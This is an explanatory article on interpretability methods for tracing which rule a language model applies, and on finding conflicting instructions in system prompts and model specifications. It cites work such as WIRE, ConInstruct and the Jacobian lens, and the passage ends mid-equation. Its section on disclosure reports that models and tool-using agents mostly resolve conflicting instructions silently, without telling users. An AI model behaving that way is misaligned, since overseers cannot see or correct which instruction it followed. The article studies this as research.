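# Tracing which rules a language model applies and detecting conflicts between them: what can be verified

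## What it means to say that a model applied a rule

Rule tracing is the attempt to establish which regularity a language model relied on when it produced an answer. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People give these models instructions, policies, worked examples and reference documents, often all in one prompt (the text the model receives). The person who wrote the instructions may want to know whether the model followed them or followed something else that happened to give the same answer. In a conventional program, one could look up the line of code that ran, but whatever rules a language model has learned are spread across billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model's predictions improve. Most methods for finding these rules come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work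 out the computations inside trained networks.

Here, a rule is a consistent mapping from a kind of input to a kind of output, such as "answer in French" or "given a city, name the capital of its state".

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. This starting vector carries little more than the token's identity and position. Each layer then reads from these vectors and adds to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) analyzes Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token.

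Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head at position $i$ compares what it is looking for (a query) with what each earlier position offers (a key), turns the matches into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and copies over a weighted mix of those positions' contents. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes how well the current vector fits a learned pattern and, if the fit is good enough, adds a learned vector of its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps, leaving out a rescaling before each, roughly as

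$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \sum_{\text{neurons } u} n_u\, w_u$$

where $W_{OV}$ is a head's learned matrix for reading and writing, $n_u$ is how strongly neuron $u$ fires, and $w_u$ is the vector it adds. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard function converts them into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the whole process starts again with that token appended.

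Every component adds to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions, and researchers can calculate how much each head or neuron contributed directly to a given word's logit. A component can also act indirectly, by changing the input to later components, so its direct contribution is only part of its effect. Within one pass, the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. If a model computes in layer 10 that Dallas is in Texas and uses that in layer 20, the residual stream has to carry that information between the two layers. Researchers look for the intermediate steps of a rule in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and position.

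A model's features are directions in its activation space that stand for recognisable concepts. Researchers don't find these features neatly labelled, because a model seems to store far more of them than it has neurons, so the features overlap and a single neuron may take part in hundreds of them (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

### Three senses of "rule"

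A rule can be an instruction in the prompt, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by the input "Egypt". It can also be a pattern that the prompt only implies, as when a user lists Japan–Tokyo, Chile–Santiago and France–Paris and then writes "Egypt". Three invoices above $1,000, each with a manager's signature, also suggest an unwritten rule. Or a rule can be a mechanism that training has built into the weights, such as whatever retrieves "Cairo" in both Egypt examples.

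A model may represent the same task differently depending on whether the prompt gives a written instruction or a set of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on about 50 tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* For each kind, they picked out the 20 attention heads whose output did most to make the model perform the task. The two lists had 7 heads in common in two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and only 4 in two 8-billion-parameter versions. The cut-off at 20 is arbitrary and the lists come from one method of ranking heads, but a detector built for instructions could well miss the same rule when the prompt gives only examples.

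The distinction between inferred patterns and learned mechanisms is less clear. Models pick up new patterns from a prompt without any change to their weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) explains this by showing that reading the context is mathematically equivalent to a small temporary edit of the MLP weights. Wessel's experiments suggest that, for some of these patterns, the examples in the prompt strengthen a mechanism the model already has. The task used triples of arbitrary words that followed either the rule ABA (the third word repeats the first) or ABB (it repeats the second). On ABA, Gemma 2-2B's accuracy rose from 17% after one example to 99% after ten. Largely the same attention heads were responsible at both points, and their effect grew up to eightfold. Whether this holds for richer rules than copying a word is an open question.

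### Ambiguity and conflict

"Meet me at the bank" is ambiguous because it has more than one reasonable reading. More context can settle it. Beckmann and Queloz use "bank" to explain attention. When "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby, attention heads carry that information to the position of "bank" and shift the word's representation towards the riverbank meaning.

Two rules can conflict even when both are clear. Suppose a system's operator writes "reply only in French" and a user writes "reply with a single English word". Both instructions apply, and no reply satisfies both. Clarifying either one further won't help, because the conflict can only be resolved by giving one priority over the other.

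Whether two rules conflict depends on the input as well as on the rules. Given "dog dog", ABA and ABB both require "dog" as the third word. Given "dog fox", ABA requires "dog" and ABB requires "fox". A single prompt can also involve both ambiguity and conflict. If its only example is "oak oak oak", which fits both rules, the intended rule is ambiguous, and the next query may be one for which the rules require different words.

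### Why correct answers are not enough

A model's answers can obey a rule without showing that the model applied it, because the same answers also fit other rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies to language models an argument for this that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, and they fit equally well a function called "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 plus 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, but the person's past answers don't show which function they were using. An answer of 125 would rule out this version of quus, but infinitely many others would still fit.

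This puzzle arises in practice. In the addition experiments of Barman and colleagues, models were almost perfect on numbers up to the longest length in their training data, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Many of the remedies the paper examined moved this drop to longer numbers, but none eliminated it.

Kripke's puzzle is also a bit milder for a trained model. The weights fix the scores for every prompt the model can take, so there is a fact about which function it computes, even though testers only see a sample. But a second difficulty would remain even with unlimited testing, because two procedures can give the same answer everywhere and still work differently. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, computes 36+59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near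 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they give 95. The researchers did not find the schoolbook step of carrying the one. A person who carries and a model that combines these two pathways may agree on every sum, so their answers alone can't show which steps produced them.

### "Applied" as a causal claim

A claim that a model applied rule R must be about what happened inside the model. It is usually defined as a causal claim that, if R's inputs or conclusion had been different inside the model, the output would have changed in the way R specifies.

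Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model might look up the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin in sentences like this. The two-step rule can be tested because it has an intermediate variable, the state. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features that stood for Texas and switched on the features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The output became "Sacramento", as the two-step rule predicts and the memorised association does not. Gibberish would have shown only that the Texas features affected the output, since damage to a network often changes what it produces.

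The same study found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so "applied" can be a matter of degree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition. Write the rule as a small causal model $H$, a set of variables with a function that computes each one from others. Write the network as a much larger causal model $L$. The network implements the rule if there is a translation $\tau$ from the network's states to the rule's states, and a matching translation $\omega$ from changes in the one to changes in the other, such that

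$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ that the translation covers. In words: make a change in the network, let it run and translate the outcome, and the result is the same as translating the change first and running the rule.

One example is a rule over four inputs that checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results agree. A small network can represent the first result with a pair of neurons, one computing $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the other $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the inputs match, so the pair represents the variable "the first two match", which neither neuron represents alone. In earlier work on networks trained on this task, Geiger and others could not match the results to groups of neurons. They succeeded only after rotating the activation space, so that a variable became a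 direction across many neurons. Researchers disagree about how much freedom the mapping from variables to activations should have, since a flexible enough mapping would make it possible to find almost any rule in almost any network.

Large models rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers usually swap activations between many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps after which the network and the rule agree (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

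A model can apply a rule and still get the answer wrong. If it placed Dallas in Oklahoma and answered "Oklahoma City", it would have followed the two-step rule from a false premise. Geiger and colleagues include the possibility of error in their account of representation. For an internal state to represent something, they require that the state carries information about it, that the system uses that information, and that the state can misrepresent it.

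### Probes and interventions

A probe tests the first of these conditions. It is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To look for "the state is Texas", a researcher collects prompts for which this is true and prompts for which it is false, runs the model on all of them, records the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector. If it predicts well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the information is present at that layer and position. Because the probe doesn't change how the model runs, it can establish only a correlation.

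An intervention tests the second condition, use. The researcher changes activations during a run, lets the later computations proceed as usual, and compares the new output with the original. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to a typical value. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another input. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. Researchers can rerun a transformer on the same prompt with only one thing changed, which is seldom possible in experiments on brains or economies.

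### Five grades of evidence

Evidence that a model applied R comes in roughly five grades.

1. **The model says that it used R.** This is cheap, and it leaves open whether the text has anything to do with the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic from the descriptions in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

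2. **R's variables can be read from the activations.** What remains open is whether the model uses them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the case of refusal. A probe that predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal is decodable there. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that drives both the probe's reading and the refusal.

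3. **Changing the variables changes the output as R predicts.** Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B two words and no examples, then patched in activations from prompts with ten examples. With activations from ABA prompts the model repeated the first word 56% of the time, up from 1%. With activations from ABB prompts it repeated the second 73% of the time, up from 8%. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the activations carried the rule. This grade leaves open whether other routes do the same job on an ordinary run, whether the result extends to other prompts, and whether the change touched only what the researcher meant it to touch. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recount a worrying case of the last kind. Makelov and others patched the direction that seemed to carry a feature and got the expected change, then got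 the same change from a direction at right angles to it.

4. **A circuit for R reproduces the behaviour.** A circuit is a set of connected components that, on the researcher's account, carries out the computation. Run without the rest of the model, it should give the model's answers, and there are several measures of how closely it does. A good score leaves open whether a different circuit would do as well, and what happens on inputs outside the test set. Lin and Liu argue that researchers tend to skip this step. They read ten well-known papers, chosen by hand, and in eight of them a validation score stood in, fully or partly, for a statement of the assumptions that the causal claim needed.

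5. **A proof covers every input in a stated set.** Nothing inside the set is left to sampling, though inputs outside it remain open. So do the intermediate steps, unless the theorem mentions them. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99. Someone who ran all of them in one fixed wording, and found every answer right, would have proved by exhaustion that the model adds correctly on that set. They still wouldn't know whether it carries the one.

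## Finding conflicting rules and building inputs that separate them

To learn from a model's answers which of two rules it applied, a tester needs an input for which the rules require different answers. Such an input exposes a conflict in the text if both rules are written instructions, but is just a good test question if they are rival guesses about what the model learned in training. This work requires only the rules and the model's answers. It is best done before looking at activations, because a researcher who traces a circuit on inputs where both rules give the same answer may name the circuit after the wrong rule.

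### Conflicts in written rules

Long prompts can plainly contradict themselves. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. One instruction in this prompt was to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool called TodoWrite, while the steps for committing code included "NEVER use TodoWrite". Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled 21 problems by hand, including four direct contradictions over this tool. By Mason's count, simple code would have caught 20 of the 21 without any language model, by comparing what each block covers and whether it commands or forbids.

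Whether these are real contradictions depends on how the rules are interpreted. Someone could reasonably read the ban as an exception to the general rule, since committing code is a special case. A program that only matches "always" against "never" can't distinguish an exception from a contradiction, and more elaborate methods have the same problem.

### How WIRE searches for conflicts

*Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents WIRE, a pipeline that looks for pairs of rules within one prompt that can conflict and tests what models do when those rules conflict. Yan, Chen and Zhang ran it on six public prompts, which they call policies, for products including ChatGPT and the coding agents OpenHands and Lovable.

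WIRE first extracts the rules. It keeps the exact wording of every passage that places a standing constraint on the model's behaviour, and drops headings, explanations and most examples. The six policies yielded 276 rules.

Next it encodes each rule as one or more clauses in a small formal language called PyRule. A clause records when the rule applies, whether it requires or forbids something, what that something is, and which choice it governs, such as the format of a reply or whether to edit a file. PyRule also has softer forms ("prefer", "avoid", "permit"), but WIRE doesn't count these as conflicts. Two rules from one coding policy come out roughly like this:

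- Rule 3: if the code needs refactoring (restructuring to make it more efficient), *require* an edit to the file.
- Rule 9: if the feature the user wants already exists, *forbid* edits to the file.

The 276 rules became 560 clauses, which gave 30,944 pairs to compare. WIRE discards pairs that govern different choices and pairs that can't clash, such as two prohibitions. For each pair that is left, it runs a satisfiability check: a solver looks for some combination of circumstances that makes a logical formula true. The formula is

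$$\phi_i \wedge \phi_j \wedge \kappa_{ij}$$

where $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the conditions under which the two clauses apply, and $\kappa_{ij}$ states that their demands are incompatible, for instance because one clause requires the very action that the other forbids. So if the formula is satisfiable, the rules can clash. For rules 3 and 9 the solver's answer is inefficient code that already contains the feature. After this step 170 pairs of rules remained, or about one for every 180 comparisons.

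The solver outputs a list of conditions, which WIRE turns into a request a user might type. It first searches public collections of conversations and coding tasks for a message that already meets the conditions. If none does, it adds a sentence or two to a real message, and if that fails, it writes a request from scratch. A language model then checks that the request is concrete and that both rules apply to it. This process produced 1,402 scenarios.

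Finally, Yan and colleagues gave the scenarios to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and MiniMax-M2, with the original policy as the system prompt and usually five attempts per scenario. They tested two of the policies on only one model each. Another language model judged every response against the original wording of both rules. Of the 13,335 responses where both rules still applied and the judge could reach a verdict on both, 35.4% satisfied both rules, 17.7% only the rule that came earlier in the policy, 24.4% only the later one, and 22.5% neither. Finding the scenarios, running the models and judging the responses cost about $374.

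### How a response can satisfy two "conflicting" rules

The 35.4% looks impossible at first. If the rules really conflict, the figure should be zero.

This happens because the solver compares clauses, while the judge goes back to the full sentences. Yan and colleagues give an example from the ChatGPT policy. One rule is to generate images straight away without asking questions, unless the image includes the user. The next is to ask for a photo if the image does include the user. Compared as clauses, these conflict, because one requires image generation and the other forbids it. In the scenario, the user asks for two pictures, one of the Eiffel Tower under storm clouds and one of themselves standing in front of it. The rules apply to different parts of this message, so a model can follow both by drawing the first picture and asking for a photo for the second.

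Other pairs contain an exception that the encoding missed, or have branches that don't conflict. Some of the 35.4% may also come from judging errors, since a human rater agreed with only 84.2% of the judge's labels. The 170 pairs are best treated as candidates for a person to inspect.

If two rules say only "edit the file" and "don't edit the file", a model must obey one of them. The 22.5% of responses that satisfied neither rule must therefore have failed at something else the rules ask for, such as making the right kind of edit. Models also break single rules when nothing conflicts with them, and Yan and colleagues didn't run the scenarios with one rule removed. They state clearly that the 64.6% of responses that broke at least one rule doesn't measure how much harm the conflicts did.

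The results also depend on whether models can make actual tool calls. Allowing these calls, with simulated outputs, raised the share that satisfied both rules from 26.0% to 40.0% on the policy for an agent called Manus, but only from 20.0% to 22.5% on Lovable's policy.

### Reading rules in context

Another approach leaves the rules in ordinary language, which keeps their exceptions and examples. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* to audit OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. They extracted 405 rules. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 80,000 checks, so they grouped the rules by topic into 32 batches. Each batch held rules of equal authority, because the Model Spec already settles conflicts between authority levels by ranking them.

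Xie and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 5 only to report conflicts in these batches. It listed 221, and human reviewers accepted three. They then required each report to include a concrete situation, an argument that no response could satisfy both rules, and an argument that the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. This time the model reported 13 conflicts, and the reviewers accepted five. In most of the false reports from the longer list, the model had overlooked an exception, a worked example or a response that would have satisfied both rules.

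In one accepted case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and nothing else, because another program will read the output. One rule forbids adding comments to such output, and another requires pointing out false premises. Another of the five cases is more doubtful. A user who has described putting their child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits but does not require the assistant to be polite to avoid worsening someone's worries about their self-image, and another forbids flattery. A model that withholds the reassurance therefore breaks neither rule. WIRE would have left this pair out. Five accepted conflicts is also a small number for comparing methods, and nobody knows how many the Model Spec contains.

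Some conflicts are hard to see in the text of the rules. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), researchers asked two models which rules in a store of coding rules would conflict with a new one. Neither model found the real conflict in five attempts, and the two conflicting rules had no vocabulary in common. Rerunning a recorded input exposed the problem immediately, because a calculation that used to return 29.75 now crashed with a type error. In a second test, the researchers wrote rules to oppose existing ones. With the same prompt, one model identified nine of the eleven opposing pairs and the other only five.

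Testers can also look for conflicts in what models do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios that force a trade-off between values, and treats disagreement between models as a hint that the specification is unclear or contradictory. Xie and colleagues object that models also disagree because their training differs, and that this method misses a real conflict if every model settles it the same way. These objections seem right, but they are a reason to combine behavioral tests with audits of the specification's text. Scenarios from an audit make good test inputs, and disagreement between models is a good reason to reread the text.

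### Whether models notice, and whether they say so

Finding conflicting instructions would take much less work if models reported them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 100 writing and planning tasks. GPT-4o added detailed constraints to each task, then wrote further constraints that contradicted them. For example, an email might need exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators fixed unclear cases, such as "150–200 words" against "brief", which didn't qualify as a conflict because "brief" has no definite length. This gave 864 instructions with one conflict each, alongside the 100 originals without conflicts.

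Asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the better models did well. He and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% on this test and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. A model that always answered "yes, there is a conflict" would score about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's 67.1% is no evidence that it can detect conflicts.

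When the same models received the instructions as ordinary tasks, most of them answered without mentioning the conflicts. GPT-4o did so 97.5% of the time when the instruction contained one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% and chose a resolution and said so in the other 9%. When a prompt was added telling the model to check for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the conflicting instructions, but also on 40% of those without conflicts.

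*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with broader instructions. It tested five small to mid-sized models on eight pairs of opposed personas, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Each pair appeared in one system prompt with equal authority. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, but declared it in only 22% of ordinary answers. Of the ordinary answers, 45% took one side and another 30% looked like compromises, though about a third of those compromises still leaned towards one persona.

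The gap between 72% and 22% is partly due to scoring. In the direct check, a model got credit for saying that the personas were "in tension", but the 22% counts only answers that said the two couldn't both be satisfied. Another 36% mentioned some tension, so by the looser standard the comparison is 72% against 58%. The direct check also had no compatible pairs, so a model that called every pair incompatible would have got a perfect score. He and colleagues' test doesn't have this weakness, and its gap is also large, so the general finding probably holds. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

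Agents that act through tools disclose even less. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 1,383 runs in which a user's saved preference conflicted with a written procedure. The agents disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89.0% of runs, stated it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Of the 887 runs in which the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, 98.8% contained no text besides the call. Someone reading the log would see the action but no sign of the conflict. The tester has to infer from the outcome which instruction the agent followed, which is possible only if the two instructions lead to different outcomes.

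### A small example with five inputs

Suppose a model sorts strings of brackets into "valid" and "invalid", and we have two guesses about the rule it applies. Under EQUAL-COUNT, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under NESTED, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one.

| Input | NESTED | EQUAL-COUNT |
|---|---|---|
| `()` | valid | valid |
| `(())` | valid | valid |
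| `(()` | invalid | invalid |
| `())` | invalid | invalid |
| `)(` | invalid | valid |

Only the fifth input separates the rules, and adding more inputs like the first four wouldn't help. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses the same pair of rules and tests trained models on strings that have equal counts but aren't properly nested. A model that rejected all of these strings had learned NESTED, and one that accepted all of them had learned EQUAL-COUNT.

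If the model calls `)(` invalid, that rules out EQUAL-COUNT but doesn't establish NESTED. The model might be checking for equal counts and an opening bracket at the start. That rule also rejects `)(`, but it accepts `())(`, which NESTED rejects. This is Kripke's puzzle on a small scale. In practice, testers can list the candidates they take seriously and make sure each pair disagrees on at least one input. A good result then supports one rule only over the others on the list.

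### Why training can't choose between coextensive rules

Two rules are coextensive on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in it. NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT are coextensive on the first four strings. If two rules are coextensive on all of a model's training data, there may be no general answer as to which one that data teaches.

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers, with 26 million parameters, on documents in which two rules always give the same answer. The documents are in an artificial language. Translated into English, one might state three times that Anna lives in Oslo, later state once that she lives in Rome, and then ask where she lives. The right answer is the latest value, Rome. Since the old value always appears several times and the new one exactly once, a model can answer every training document correctly by taking either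 the most recent value or the rarest one.

They made 25 versions of the language, which differed in how often the old value appeared and how far the update was from the question. They trained three models on each version, using different random seeds for the starting weights and data order. All 75 models reached at least 0.999 accuracy.

To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited the test documents. They kept the first "Oslo" and changed the other two to "Rome". Rome is still the latest value and still the right answer, but now Oslo is the rare one. The length of the document and the position of the answer stay the same. Then they measured how far the edit shifted the model towards Oslo:

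$$\Delta = \left[\log \frac{p(\text{Oslo})}{p(\text{Rome})}\right]_{\text{edited}} - \left[\log \frac{p(\text{Oslo})}{p(\text{Rome})}\right]_{\text{original}}$$

$\Delta$ should be positive for a model that favours rare values, negative for one that favours repeated values, and close to zero for one that uses only recency. For each model, Liao and Liang reported the share of 400 test documents on which $\Delta$ was positive.

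In 13 of the 25 versions, this share differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme version, the three models' shares were 10%, 48% and 98%. The sampling error was only about 2.5 points, so a researcher who trained a single model could have found overwhelming statistical evidence for either of two opposite conclusions, depending on the seed. Testing more documents wouldn't have helped, because the variation was between training runs.

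This follows from what training minimises, which is the average loss over the training data $D$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(y(x) \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y(x)$ is the right answer to document $x$. If one network follows recency and another follows rarity, and they are equally confident in their answers, both give the same probability to $y(x)$ on every document in $D$. Their losses are therefore identical, and the objective doesn't favor either. Which rule a run learns depends on other things, such as the starting weights, the order of the data and the length of training. When Liao and Liang doubled the training schedule for some versions and kept the seed the same, the share moved by up to 55 points.

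The data still had some influence. Averaged over seeds and distances, the share rose from 48% when the old value appeared three times to 96% when it appeared twelve times. So the training process may be biased toward one outcome even though the loss isn't, but the bias was too weak to predict what any single model would do.

The result also depends on when the test is run. Early in training, many models copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before the model learned to look up the right entry gave a strongly negative result, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for a preference for repeated values. In one run, the result stayed mostly negative for thousands of steps after accuracy had reached 1.000, and then reversed.

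If two rules coincide on all the training data, any input that separates them has to come from outside that data. The edited documents, with three Romes, were unlike anything the models had seen. A separating test therefore shows how one model extrapolates, not what the training data taught or what the next version will do, so testers should repeat it for each version. Liao and Liang's models are tiny and their language is artificial, but the argument about the loss doesn't depend on size. With a large commercial model, though, outsiders rarely know which rules coincided in the training data.

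### A checklist for test inputs

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) lists "respond in English" and "respond in French" as a good conflict. Instructions too vague to have a clear opposite make bad test material, and so do descriptions of the task.

1. Match the wording. The two versions of a test should differ only in what separates the rules, with the same length, tone and layout. It also helps to know how much an irrelevant change matters. Liao and Liang made an edit of the same size to an entry that the question wasn't about, and it moved the log-odds by no more than 0.015. Lee and colleagues reworded the phrase that joined their two personas and compared how the answers split between taking a side, compromising and so on. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), rewording shifted the split by 0.032 on average, against 0.283 for a real change in how the prompt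 framed the personas.

2. Swap the order. He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. If French always comes second, a preference for French and a preference for the last instruction look the same. Testers should check each pair of rules separately, because averages can hide the effect. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, swapping the personas moved the average answer by only 0.1 on a scale from −2 to +2, but for the buyer and seller it moved by 0.8.

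3. Test each rule alone. A model that can't write decent French will answer in English whatever its priorities are. Lee and colleagues ran every persona by itself and confirmed that the two in each pair pulled answers at least 2.6 points apart on the same scale. WIRE has no such test, which is why its failures are hard to interpret. A pair of compatible rules of similar length is worth adding too, to see how often the model slips when it merely has two things to remember.

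4. Write an automatic check for every outcome, including the awkward ones. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) sorts replies by whether the model chose one of the options, left the conflict unresolved, did something that neither instruction asked for, followed several at once or took no action. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, chose an option in only 51% of its usable replies with its reasoning mode off. A checker that looked for French and counted everything else as English would have put much of the remainder down to the English rule. A language-identification program can handle this example. Where only a language model can judge the answers, testers should compare its verdicts with something they can count, as Lee and colleagues did when they counted digits to see whether an answer leaned towards their "quantitative analyst" or their "plain-speaking explainer".

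## Reading intermediate steps from a model's activations

An input on which two rules give different answers shows which rule the model's answer agrees with, but not the intermediate steps, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example. A researcher can train a probe to detect Texas, but only after guessing that Texas matters and collecting labelled examples. A lens is a fixed map that turns any activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words, so a researcher can notice steps that nobody thought to test for.

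### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the first lens of this kind, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes the matrix that turns the last residual-stream vector into token scores, called the unembedding matrix or $W_U$, and applies it to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model does before this step anyway, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the list of words the model would have predicted if it had stopped at layer $\ell$.

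This only makes sense if layer $\ell$ and the last layer use the same directions for the same concepts. Near the end of the network they roughly do, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it in place. In earlier layers the match is worse, and the lists are often unreadable.

One way to correct for this is the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. It is suited to predicting the output, but not to finding the steps before it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. A map trained to predict outputs picks up anything that usually goes with the current activation, including things that later layers have yet to compute.

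### The Jacobian lens

In the same paper, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how an activation affects the output. A small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at every position $t' \ge t$. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian, $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$, describes the relationship. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier one.

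Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over starting positions, over all later positions, and over a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

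$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in a particular prompt. Suppose a small push in the "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten contexts, and also raises the score of "8" by 5 in the one context with a question about legs. A Jacobian from that context alone would rank "8" first. Across all ten contexts, "spider" gains an average of 1 and "8" an average of only 0.5, so the direction is correctly labeled "spider".

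Counting later positions also improves the lens. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves basketball at "Jordan", several words before it needs to output the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, uses this example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, to explain why a lens tied to the next word does worse. He notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in the Anthropic paper's quantitative tests, so most of the improvement comes from the later positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point mathematically. It treats the readout as an expectation over what the model may go on to output, and finds that the readout concentrates on the near future and on a few concepts at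 a time.

Averaging cancels out effects that point in different directions in different contexts. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive which features remain after averaging. These "coherent features" are, roughly, directions along which a small change grows as it passes through the later layers, and does so in much the same way across contexts. They checked the prediction on a toy transformer and on an exact statistical model of the same task. If it holds for large models, the lens will tend to miss a variable whose effect depends heavily on context, even one that is important on the prompt being examined.

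### Swapping spider for ant

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". In the middle layers, the lens ranks "spider" near the top, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

So far this is the second grade of evidence, a variable that someone can read from the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers need to replace "spider" with something else and leave the rest of the activation alone. The lens provides the means. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ belongs to one token and is a direction in the residual stream, called that token's lens vector. To exchange a source concept $s$ for a target concept $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute

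$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

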